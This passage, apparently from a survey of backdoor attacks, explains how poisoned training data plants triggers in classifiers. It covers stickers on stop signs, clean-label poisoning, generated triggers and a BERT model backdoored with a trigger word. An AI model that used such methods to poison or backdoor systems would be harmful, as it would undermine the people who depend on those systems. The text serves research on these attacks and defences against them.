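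A backdoor would be easy to build if the trainer could redesign the network. Gu and colleagues sketch one with three parts: a normal classifier, a separate network that detects the trigger, and a final layer that outputs the attacker's label if the detector responds and the classifier's answer otherwise. But the user would notice the extra parts, so the trainer has to produce the same behaviour in the user's own architecture only by finding suitable weights.

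### A single bright pixel

The digit experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, and a network that classified 99.5% of them correctly when trained on unaltered data. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in all the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, made copies with the bright pixel, gave the copies the chosen wrong label, and added them to the training set. They trained the network in the usual way, though for some attacks they had to adjust the training settings to make the training error converge. They repeated the experiment for all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit.

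The backdoor worked for every pair. On images without the pixel, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and for some pairs it was slightly below. On images with the pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. This highest rate came from trying to turn 1 into 5, and it corresponds to a single failure among the 1,135 images of the digit 1 in the standard MNIST test set.

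Adding more triggered copies made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly less accurate on ordinary digits. The attack succeeded even when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training images. Gu and colleagues did not look closely for the minimum, since an attacker who controls all of the training has little reason to use fewer copies. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who can only add images to the training data, and found that about 75 images (0.15% of the training set) were enough.

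### How one network learns the task and the trigger

Each triggered copy in the digit experiment differs from its original by one pixel but has a different label. The digit's shape is the same in both images, so the network can fit both labels only by using the pixel.

A simplified model shows how training does this. Suppose one unit in the network has the value $b(x) = 1$ when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose it affects only the logit of the target label $t$:

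$$z_t(x) = a_t(x) + w\,b(x)$$

Here $a_t(x)$ is the part of the score that comes from the rest of the image, and $w$ is a weight that starts near zero. For a training image with the label $t$, the cross-entropy loss changes with $w$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p_t - 1)\,b(x).$$

Images without the trigger have $b(x) = 0$, so training on them does not change $w$. Training on a triggered image with the label $t$ increases $w$ by an amount proportional to $1 - p_t$, which is large when the network assigns $t$ a low probability.

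The stop sign from the first section has logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning". An attacker adds a sticker and changes the label to "speed limit", which has a probability of 11.4%. The push on $w$ is then 0.886, close to its maximum of 1. When $w$ reaches 2, "stop" and "speed limit" tie. When it reaches 6, the sign with the sticker gets "speed limit" with a probability of 98.1%, while the same sign without the sticker still gets "stop" with 84.4%. A real network doesn't start with a unit for the sticker, so training has to build one from the same errors.

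Gu and colleagues found detectors for the trigger inside their networks. The first layers of an image network contain filters, small grids of weights that pick out local patterns such as edges. In two of the networks trained on digits, some filters responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no dedicated filters, perhaps because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. However, three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present, and it did not affect the other neurons. The published pictures come from networks with other label rules (the next digit up, or a random wrong sign), so they do not directly show the single-target networks. Those networks should have much the same detectors, since they have to recognise the same mark whichever label follows.

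*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) treats the trigger as an ordinary feature that helps to predict the training labels. The researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images as class 0, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The number of triggered images therefore varied between networks. Networks trained on more triggered images gave such images the attacker's label more strongly, while their output on ordinary images stayed the same. This effect can level off, as in another test with 5% of the images poisoned, where adding more triggered images made no difference.

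### Stickers on stop signs

For traffic signs, Gu and colleagues used a network that finds signs in a photograph and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Their dataset contained 8,612 American road images. Each trigger was a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They scaled the sticker to the size of the sign in each photograph but could not match its angle. They then relabelled stop signs that had the sticker as speed-limit signs.

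| Network | Average accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy on speed-limit signs without the trigger | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A sticker can also confuse a network without a backdoor, but that explains little of the last column. In a separate comparison, such a network correctly classified 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square. Even if it had misclassified all the others as speed-limit signs, the rate would have been 18.7%, far below the backdoored network's 90.3%.

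The average accuracies support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that the networks would pass a validation test. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell by 3.6 points with the flower trigger and by 12 points with the bomb trigger. A user who set a separate threshold for each class might have rejected the bomb network, although its overall accuracy was only 2.9 points below the honestly trained network's.

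Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a physical sticker can trigger a backdoor trained with digitally added ones.

### Triggers that work from one class or from any

Gu and colleagues report the sticker's effect only on stop signs, so we don't know what it would do to a warning sign. Later definitions differ on how to classify such a backdoor. *BadPatches* (2025) calls a backdoor source-specific if the attacker takes the training images from one chosen class, and source-agnostic if they may come from any class. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) call a backdoor class-specific if the trigger works only on inputs from certain classes.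 The stop-sign backdoor is source-specific under the *BadPatches* definition, but whether it is class-specific depends on how the network would classify warning signs with the sticker.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same attack can be classified differently under the two definitions. Using German traffic signs in 43 classes, they put a box-shaped trigger on 200 signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training data, and gave them the target label. The trained network then assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered signs from that class and 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes together, so the trigger also worked on many signs from other classes.

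The trigger worked on more images when the poisoned images came from more classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, the overall rate was 95.8% when they came from ten classes and 67.1% when they came from one. Tang and colleagues also put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class. The networks, including the one whose poisoned images all came from one class, gave at least 98.7% of these images the target label. These results fit the simplified model above. Other features in an ordinary sign raise the logit of the correct label, so the trigger has to outweigh them, but it has little to outweigh in an image without a recognisable sign.

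To make the trigger work only on signs from one source class, Tang and colleagues added cover images, which show signs from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the simplified model, a cover image lowers $w$ in proportion to $p_t$, so the network makes errors if it relies on the trigger alone. It has to learn to respond to the trigger combined with the source class's features. In the notation of the first section, $P(x)$ now equals 1 only when the trigger is present and the image belongs to the source class.

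The attack needed few cover images. With mislabelled images making up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97.0% of signs from the source class and 12.1% of signs from other classes. Raising the share of cover images to 0.7% cut the success rate on other classes to 4.7%, while the rate on the source class was 97.5%. Adding more cover images brought no further improvement.

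*One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) applies the method to face recognition. The system identifies person A as person D when A wears sunglasses, but still identifies person B correctly in the same sunglasses. As the number of cover images grew, the attack's success rate on other people fell from 1.7% to 0.6%, but its success rate on person A also fell, from 97.2% to 75.8%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also mixes mislabelled and correctly labelled triggered images to keep the backdoor from affecting other classes. Its attacker only needs to be able to add training data.

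### A trigger for each label

In a single-target backdoor, the attacker must choose one wrong label before training. Gao and colleagues describe a design with several triggers, each producing its own label. If a yellow square produces "speed limit" and a flower produces "warning", the attacker can pick either label after training by using the matching sticker. The attack is still label-targeted because each trigger produces one fixed label, but the label rule $l(x)$ now depends on which trigger the input carries.

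This becomes harder as the number of labels grows, because the network has to learn more triggers and each gets a smaller share of the poisoned images. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, replace the fixed patches with a trigger generator, a second neural network that takes an image and a wanted label and produces a faint pattern to add to the image. If $T(c,x)$ is the image after the generator has added the pattern for label $c$, the goal is

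$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(T(c,x)) = c \;\text{ for every label } c,$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer. The pattern may change no pixel value by more than 0.05.

Marksman trains a classifier and a generator together. The classifier learns to label ordinary images correctly and to assign label $c$ to images with a pattern made for $c$. At intervals, the generator learns to make patterns that cause the current classifier to output $c$ more reliably. The attacker keeps the generator secret and can later use it to make the classifier assign any label to any image.

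Doan and colleagues compared this with a baseline that trains one fixed patch for each label. They tried every wrong label for every test image. The table gives success rates, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 labels.

| Data | Share of images poisoned | One patch per label | Marksman |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 labels | 10% | 48.7% (0.7) | 100.0% (0.5) |
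| CIFAR-10, 10 labels | 50% | 99.0% (5.8) | 100.0% (0.7) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 labels | 10% | 0.3% (0.2) | 99.9% (0.4) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 labels | 50% | 95.1% (5.2) | 99.9% (0.2) |

With patches, the attacker had to choose between a weak backdoor and a noticeable loss of accuracy. Marksman avoided both, but it requires the attacker to control the whole training process.

Huang and Wong (2025), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, aim for the same flexibility when the attacker can only poison the data. They classify triggers by their effect on a network trained on clean data. A positive trigger moves the input closer to the target label, a negative one moves it away, and a neutral one has no effect. Most backdoors use neutral triggers, such as a patch in the corner, so the poisoned data have to create the whole link between trigger and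 label, whereas with a positive trigger they can strengthen an existing link.

To make a trigger, Huang and Wong train their own classifier on clean data and use projected gradient descent to alter images so that it gives them the wanted label. This is the label-targeted attack described in the previous section. They add some of the altered images to the training set with the wanted labels, and alter new images in the same way at test time. Such changes seldom carry over to another network without poisoning, which trains the victim's network to respond to them.

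With 1% of the images poisoned, positive triggers had a higher success rate than one patch per label on three datasets: 98.5% against 94.7% on CIFAR-10, 85.5% against 23.6% on the 43 classes of German traffic signs, and 22.2% against 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Patches did better on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with only ten labels, where they reached 99.3% against 93.1% for positive triggers. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% increased the success rate of positive triggers on Tiny ImageNet by about 51 percentage points.

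The same study found that Marksman succeeded only 0.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data and did not control training. Doan and colleagues had reported at least 99.1% when a finished generator poisoned the data for a separately trained classifier. The amount of poison may explain the gap, since their main tests poisoned 5% to 50% of the data. But it cannot explain the results for patches, which succeeded 94.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 in Huang and Wong's tests and 48.7% of the time in Doan and colleagues' tests, which used ten times as much poison. The two studies must have implemented the patch baseline differently, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

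Later work extends backdoor attacks to more labels and other kinds of model. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, report success rates of up to 91.3% across all 1,000 ImageNet classes with nearly invisible triggers and 0.16% of the images poisoned. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so this is roughly two poisoned images per class. They design the triggers using relationships between classes. *MTAttack* (2025) plants several triggers in large vision-language models, each tied to its own target concept, and optimises them together so that the model can distinguish them.

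### Poisoning that leaves the labels correct

The attacks described so far give stamped images a wrong label, and a person who checks the training data may notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Turner and colleagues showed that finding such images can take little effort. They hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to find training images with unlikely labels. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of the 100 they had hidden.

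A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. To make the trigger lead to "bird", the attacker stamps it on pictures of birds and leaves their labels unchanged. But simply restricting the *BadNets* method in this way fails. Turner and colleagues stamped up to a quarter of the images in the target class, and the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

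The simplified model explains the failure. A stop sign with the false label "speed limit" pushed $w$ up by 0.886, because the network gave that label a probability of only 11.4%. If the attacker instead stamps a real speed-limit sign, which the network already labels correctly with a probability of 84.4%, the push is 0.156, less than a fifth as strong. It shrinks to 0.01 once the probability reaches 99%. Because the network can label these images correctly without the trigger, training does little to teach it the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) notes that when images are mislabelled, the trigger often becomes a strong shortcut to the label.

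Turner and colleagues restored the network's need to learn the trigger by making the poisoned images hard to classify. In their more effective method, they ran projected gradient descent on a separate classifier to raise the loss for the correct label, kept the changes small enough that a person would still see a bird, and then added the trigger. The changes also make the images harder for the victim's network to classify during training, so it has to rely on the trigger to get the label right. The attacker uses a label-indiscriminate technique on the training images to plant a label-targeted backdoor.

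With 75 such images, 1.5% of the target class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes. The networks' training losses support the explanation. Poisoned images with the trigger had losses no higher than those of ordinary images. The same images without the trigger kept a high loss throughout training, so the network had not learned to recognise them by their content.

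Turner and colleagues also tried making the images hard to classify with random noise instead of adversarial changes. A little noise strengthened the backdoor, but a lot weakened it. Heavy noise wipes out the content of the image, so the network learns to use the trigger when the image has no other useful features. At test time, however, the trigger must override a clearly visible cat or truck. Adversarial changes train the network better for this because they add features of a wrong class that the trigger has to outweigh.

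Many networks train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image, which can move a trigger out of its corner or cut it off. This made the original trigger almost useless. Turner and colleagues put the pattern in all four corners, and the attack then succeeded more often than it had without flips and crops. They also made the pattern fainter in the training images, which raised the number of poisoned images needed to about 300. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern at test time, and it worked on nearly all images whenever the faint one worked on more than 20%.

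Clean-label backdoors still tend to be weaker for the same amount of poison. Khaddaj and colleagues measured how often networks classified triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%. Accuracy was 11% to 13% for two mislabelled attacks, 42% for a clean-label attack with adversarial changes and 72% for one without them. A network that gave every image the target label would be right about 10% of the time, so the mislabelled attacks had almost complete control. *HalluProbe* (2026) also describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker but harder to notice.

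A clean-label trigger can also look like part of the scene. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged, so a person checking the data would see correctly labelled cats in hats. After training on this data, the network was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when a hat was added to it.

### Choosing any label without mislabelling

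Until 2025, attackers who wanted to choose any label generally had to mislabel images. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FFCBA*, repeated two strong single-target clean-label attacks for every label, with average success rates of 11.1% and 15.3%. The triggers for each label have to outweigh the image's natural content, resemble one another, and differ from the triggers for every other label.

The positive triggers of Huang and Wong meet these conditions fairly well. In their clean-label version, they alter a picture of a dog so that it looks even more like a dog to their own classifier, and keep the label "dog". The trigger is thus exaggerated evidence for the label. Turner and colleagues instead weaken the evidence for the correct label so that the network needs a separate trigger. With 10% of the images poisoned, Huang and Wong's attack succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, 39.8%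 on German traffic signs and 24.0% on Tiny ImageNet. Using one patch per label succeeded 10.8%, 0.03% and 0.8% of the time, respectively.

Yin and colleagues train a generator to produce such evidence, using a substitute classifier as a guide. They offer two versions:

- FSBA blends fine detail from a random second image into each training image, which makes the substitute less likely to recognise it. The generator then learns to add faint noise that restores the original label. To succeed, the noise must be stronger evidence for the class than the disturbance is against it.
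- FMBA first teaches the generator to move images from other classes into the target class. It then adjusts the noise on images that really belong to the target class, since these are the ones the attacker will poison.

In both versions, the generator also learns to place the altered images near the centre of the target class in the substitute's internal representation, which makes the triggers for each label consistent. The attacker adds the noise to a few correctly labelled images from every class, about 20 per class on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.4%.

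Both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time in the main tests on three datasets with 10, 90 and 100 labels, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. When the victim's network had a different design from the substitute, FSBA's success rate fell as low as 62.1%, while FMBA's stayed above 99%. These rates are higher than Huang and Wong's and required far less poison, but the two studies used different networks and triggers, and Yin and colleagues started from pre-trained classifiers.

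Part of this success does not depend on the backdoor. Yin and colleagues also tried FMBA's noise on two networks trained without poisoned data, using the dataset with 100 labels. It produced the chosen label 29.7% and 27.3% of the time, compared with more than 99% after poisoning. In roughly three cases out of ten, the noise therefore worked as an ordinary label-targeted adversarial example. These cases do not meet the definition in *BadNets*, which requires the backdoored network's output to differ from that of an honestly trained network. This is much less of a problem with a bright pixel or a Post-it note, because an honestly trained network does not strongly associate either with the target label.

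Generated triggers are also harder to use on physical objects than the sticker. Yin and colleagues imagine an attacker who steers a self-driving car by slightly modifying roadside signs, but their experiments add noise to digital images. Gao and colleagues had already objected that invisible triggers are unlikely to survive changes in angle, distance and lighting. The noise also depends on the image, so the attacker must run the generator on each picture before the classifier receives it, whereas the Post-it note on the stop sign needed no access to the camera or its images.

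## Triggers that lead to no single chosen label

In the backdoors described so far, the attacker chooses one wrong label for each triggered image. An attacker who only wants mistakes doesn't need to choose one, so the same trigger can lead to different labels on different images. Attackers have tried three rules for assigning these labels: the next class in order, a random wrong label, and an even spread over all the wrong labels.

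### The next class in order

Gu and colleagues tested the next-class rule on handwritten digits and called it an all-to-all attack. They labelled each triggered copy of a digit as the next digit, so 0 became 1, and 9 became 0. On average, the trained network failed to follow the rule for 0.56% of triggered images. Its error rate on digits without the trigger was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the attack.

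An error rate of 0.56% is low, but it is six times the highest rate in the single-target experiments. With a single target, the network only has to detect the trigger, while under the next-class rule it also has to recognise the digit. It should therefore fail on triggered images about as often as on ordinary ones, which is what happened.

The simplified model from the previous section, in which the trigger adds a fixed amount to one logit, cannot produce this behaviour. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed amount $v_i$ to the logit of every label $i$. To turn an image of digit $i$ into $i+1$, it has to overcome the lead of the correct label:

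$$v_{i+1} - v_i > z_i(x) - z_{i+1}(x) > 0.$$

This must hold for all ten digits. Adding the left-hand sides around the loop from 0 to 9 and back to 0 gives zero, because every $v_i$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Zero can't be greater than a sum of positive numbers, so no fixed amounts will work, and the trigger's effect must depend on the digit. Gu and colleagues picture this as a second copy of the network, with its labels shifted by one, that takes over when the trigger appears.

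The next-class rule counts as targeted under Gu and colleagues' test from the first section, although *BadBone* calls it untargeted. Gu and colleagues' example of a targeted attack swaps two labels, so the wrong label also depends on the class of the original image. Work on detection describes the next-class rule similarly. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) arranges the classes in a loop of sources and targets, and in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) each source class has its own target class.

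In *BadBone*, by Yang, Wen and colleagues, the attack succeeds if triggered images get any wrong label. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) defines untargeted attacks in the same way. The poisoned images in *BadBone* could be identical to those of Gu and colleagues, who count the attack as successful only when an image gets the next label.

Under this rule, the attacker knows which label a trigger will produce but has little choice over it. If the order is stop, speed limit, warning, a sticker makes the model label every stop sign "speed limit", just as in the single-target attack. On a warning sign, the same sticker produces "stop", and the attacker cannot make it produce "speed limit". Because the attacker still fixes every output before training, "targeted" describes the rule better, even when someone uses it only to cause mistakes.

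*BadBone* attacks networks that users adapt without retraining. The user leaves the network's weights alone and learns a border of pixels, called a visual prompt, which goes around every image and makes the network perform a new task. Yang and colleagues poisoned the network so that the backdoor would work once the user had learned such a border. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10:

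| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.10% | 50.88% |
| Poisoned, next class | 86.14% | 92.38% |
| Poisoned, random wrong label | 81.76% | 65.06% |

The clean network is a poor baseline because it mislabels nearly half of all images even without a trigger. The poisoned networks are far more accurate on ordinary images because the attacker trained them on pictures like the user's. The trigger raised the poisoned networks' error rates above their own rates on ordinary images by about 79 percentage points with the next-class rule and 47 points with random labels. The next-class rule worked about as well elsewhere, with error rates of 92% to 98% across three networks and three datasets. These figures count any wrong label, so they don't show how often the networks gave the next class's label.

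### Random wrong labels

Random labels worked much better in the traffic-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, where accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3% overall and below 2% for each of the three kinds of sign. Accuracy on ordinary signs was 86.4%, compared with 89.3% for the single-target network with the same sticker and 90.0% for the network without a backdoor.

The number of labels may explain part of the difference from *BadBone*. A network can't predict a random label from the image, so the best it can do on new images is to divide the probability equally among the wrong labels. With $N$ labels, its average cross-entropy loss is then $\ln(N-1)$. If it is merely unsure and divides the probability among all $N$ labels, including the correct one, the loss is $\ln N$. Ruling out the correct label therefore lowers the loss by only

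$$\ln N - \ln(N-1) = \ln\frac{N}{N-1},$$

which is 0.405 for the three kinds of traffic sign and 0.105 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With more labels, training has less to gain from the last step that the attacker needs. The next-class rule has no such problem, because a network that follows it perfectly can bring the loss close to zero. The two studies also used different networks, images and training methods, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

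"Random" describes how the attacker labelled the training images. The trained network is usually a fixed calculation, so it gives the same triggered photograph the same label every time, although different photographs can get different labels.

A classifier can give each input a fixed answer and still spread its answers over many labels. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes classifiers that fit all their training labels, including the wrong ones, and then reproduce the pattern of errors on new inputs. In one test, decision trees trained on data with part of class 2 relabelled as class 1 made the same mistake on new inputs. A network that memorises random labels may similarly scatter new triggered images across many labels.

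A network that learns to give labels nearly equal probabilities on triggered inputs may still predict the same label for all of them. Suppose it gives every triggered stop sign a probability of 50.1% for "speed limit" and 49.9% for "warning". It will then predict "speed limit" every time.

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses random labels to help the owner of a public dataset detect models trained on it without permission. The owner adds some images that contain a trigger and have random labels, then checks whether the trigger lowers a suspect model's probability for the correct label. A single-target backdoor could serve the same purpose, but anyone who learned the trigger could then make the model give the target label.

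With 10% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the trained network mislabelled 92.3% of triggered images. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 90.6%, down from 92.5%. To measure the spread, Li and colleagues take the images of each true class $j$ separately and calculate the entropy of the predicted labels,

$$H_j = -\sum_i P_i^{(j)} \ln P_i^{(j)},$$

where $P_i^{(j)}$ is the share of images from class $j$ that get label $i$. They then average over all images. The score is 0 if all the images of each class get the same label, and with natural logarithms it is 2.30 if they spread evenly over ten labels. The random-label network scored 2.25, and a single-target backdoor made with the *BadNets* method scored 0.

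The spread of labels makes it hard to choose the label for a particular image, but someone with access to the model could test many triggered images and keep one that happens to get the wanted label. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the watermark is harmless because nobody can use it to control the model's answers.

### The collapse onto one label

An attacker can also train the network to give the correct label a low probability whenever the trigger is present, without using any wrong labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) mention this possibility in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, writing that an attacker may let the network choose the closest class.

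In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks With Imperceptible Trigger*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network together with a trigger generator, using a loss meant to produce random wrong labels. They reported a success rate of 96.48% on CIFAR-10. One of them, Yinghao Wu, later re-examined the attack with Liyan Zhang in *CUBA*. Of 1,000 triggered images from class 1, 890 got the label of class 6. Wu and Zhang attribute this to the loss, which only pushed triggered images away from the correct label, so the network learned the shortcut of choosing the nearest wrong one.

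The three-label example from the section on altered images shows how this can happen. B was already ahead of C, and raising the loss on the correct label A raised B's score faster than C's, so the gap between them kept widening. Images of one class usually resemble the same neighbouring class, so most of them end up with the same wrong label.

The collapsed attack still succeeds as an untargeted attack under the definition in *BadNets*, which requires only a wrong label. The attacker also did not choose class 6, which emerged from training. But anyone who has tested the network can now predict the label for most triggered images of class 1, and Wu and Zhang object that the attack has in effect become targeted. A detector that looks for a single target label may also catch it more easily.

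### An even spread over the wrong labels

Wu and Zhang designed CUBA to prevent the collapse. The attacker controls all of training and uses a second network to add a faint trigger to each image. In the full-range version, triggered images should spread evenly over all the wrong labels. In the narrow-range version, they should spread over a few labels near the correct one, so the attacker keeps some control over the kind of mistake.

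The main change is in the loss for triggered images. Instead of taking the negative logarithm of one label's probability, CUBA adds up the negative logarithms for every label except the correct one:

$$L = -\sum_{i \neq y} \ln p_i.$$

This sum becomes large if any wrong label has a probability near zero and is smallest when all the wrong labels share the probability equally. In the three-label example, reducing the sum moves the logits of A, B and C in the direction (−1.33, +0.51, +0.82). C now rises faster than B and catches up, whereas the simpler loss widened the gap between them.

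CUBA also divides the logit vector by its length before applying softmax in this loss. Without this step, a network can lower an ordinary cross-entropy loss by making its logits larger, which makes it increasingly confident. Wu and Zhang argue that this overconfidence leads the network to associate triggered images with one label.

To measure how evenly the predictions spread over $H$ possible labels, they use a dispersion score,

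$$DS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\Big(p_j - \frac{1}{H}\Big)^2},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of successful attacks that ended in label $j$. An even spread scores 1. If all the predictions fall on one label, the score is $1 - \sqrt{H-1}/H$, which is 0.7 for ten labels. The table gives the results for the full-range version, with the accuracy of a clean network in brackets. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

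| Data | Success rate | Clean accuracy | Dispersion | Lowest possible dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 labels | 99.99% | 99.45% (99.58%) | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 labels | 99.79% | 93.49% (93.91%) | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| German traffic signs, 43 labels | 99.94% | 98.36% (98.69%) | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 labels | 98.84% | 74.60% (74.98%) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The attack almost always caused a mistake and barely affected ordinary images. Limiting the number of possible wrong labels made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the success rate was 99.77% with five labels and 99.71% with two.

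The dispersion scores are harder to interpret because the lowest possible score rises with the number of labels, so scores for different datasets aren't comparable. The score for CIFAR-10 is 76% of the way from its lowest possible value to 1, while the score for CIFAR-100 is only about 70% of the way, even though CIFAR-100 appears to have a more even spread.

A high score doesn't show that the labels are random either. If a test set has 100 images of each of ten classes and a backdoor follows the next-class rule perfectly, each label receives 100 triggered images, so every $p_j$ is 0.1 and the dispersion score is a perfect 1. That is higher than CUBA's own score on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker fixed every label in advance. The score is this high because the formula pools the images of all classes and doesn't account for the true class of each image. For the images of one class, the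 next-class rule would score 0.7. The entropy score of Li and colleagues, which treats each true class separately, would be 0.

Pooling also affects the comparison with the earlier attack. Wu and Zhang calculated that attack's score of 0.7325, which is close to the minimum, from images of class 1 only. If images of other classes collapsed onto other labels, the pooled score could be much higher. The 890 images are good evidence of a collapse in class 1, but a fair comparison would calculate both attacks' scores class by class.

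Several earlier attacks contradict Wu and Zhang's statement that all existing backdoor attacks are targeted. They include the random-label experiment in *BadNets*, the watermark of Li and colleagues, and the attack in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) on networks that locate objects in pictures. The attack that Wu and Zhang criticise was also meant to be untargeted, even if it collapsed in practice. Li and colleagues had made the same mistake in 2022, when they wrote that all existing backdoor attacks were targeted, as had Xue and colleagues in 2024, when they wrote that existing attacks could only cause targeted errors. None of these earlier attacks contradicts Wu and Zhang's narrower claim that CUBA is the first untargeted backdoor to let the attacker control the range of wrong labels.

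### When the set of labels changes

A label rule refers to a particular set of labels, which a user may replace. Gu and colleagues tested this with their American traffic-sign network. In their scenario, a user downloads the network and adapts it to a Swedish dataset, which sorts signs into five categories instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which detect visual features, and retrains the three final layers from scratch on Swedish signs without triggers.

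In this setting, Gu and colleagues no longer specify which label a triggered sign should receive. The attacker wants the network to classify ordinary Swedish signs accurately, but to give triggered signs any label other than the one that a network adapted from a backdoor-free original would give.

| Swedish network | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
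| From a backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a backdoored network, trigger signal × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| From a backdoored network, trigger signal × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the network derived from a backdoored one and by 2.5 points in the other. The backdoor therefore survived, but its effect was much weaker than in the American network, where random labels had reduced accuracy to 1.3%.

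No particular wrong label survived because the user discards the final layers, which connect the trigger-detecting neurons to the American labels. The neurons themselves are in the convolutional layers, which the user keeps. During retraining, the new connections start with random weights, and each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the neuron that feeds it. The trigger neurons are inactive on ordinary Swedish signs, so their connections stay close to their random starting values. When the trigger appears, the neurons send a strong signal through these connections, which disturbs the scores in a direction that nobody chose.

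Gu and colleagues strengthened the effect by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons before releasing the network. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered signs was 25 points below that of the honestly derived network. Larger factors also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs further. The accuracy gap between ordinary and triggered signs levelled off at about 28 points from a factor of 50, so raising the factor further only made the network worse in general.

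An attacker who plans for retraining can preserve a chosen label. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, tied the trigger to internal features instead of the final label. Suppose an attacker wants future face-recognition systems to mistake other people for a certain employee. The attacker designs a trigger and adjusts the network so that any face with the trigger produces nearly the same internal features as the employee's face. The attacker then releases the network without the employee's name among its labels. If a company later adds that name and trains the last layers on ordinary photographs, it unknowingly completes the backdoor, because the new layers learn to connect those features with the employee.

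This works only if the new set of labels includes the attacker's target and the user leaves the relevant layers unchanged. Of the four defences Yao and colleagues tried, only retraining more layers disrupted the attack, and this sometimes reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) also notes that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor, and proposes one that stays hidden until a user fine-tunes the entire model.

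Even without such planning, a backdoor can cause nearly all inputs with the trigger to get a single label. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, planted a backdoor in BERT, a language model from 2018, so that film reviews beginning with the word "Trump" were classified as negative. They then kept the model's weights fixed and trained a new final layer for a different task, sorting texts into 14 categories such as companies, films and animals. The new classifier put 99.88% of texts with the trigger word in the category "Animal", compared with 6.09% of texts without it. The backdoor had probably made BERT's output similar for all texts with the trigger, so the new final layer gave nearly all of them the same label.

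On a grammar task, the model labeled most triggered sentences "unacceptable" if the original target was "negative" and "acceptable" if it was "positive". The attacker had chosen neither of these labels and would probably not want them, because such a lopsided result could make the user suspicious, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

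## Malware detectors, where there are only two labels

A malware detector usually has just two labels, "malicious" and "benign", so a misclassified file can receive only one wrong label. Asking which wrong label the attacker wants is therefore mostly pointless for a single file, but it still matters for a backdoor, which acts on every file that carries the trigger.

### One file

With two labels, the probabilities add up to 1:

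$$p_\text{benign}(x) = 1 - p_\text{malicious}(x).$$

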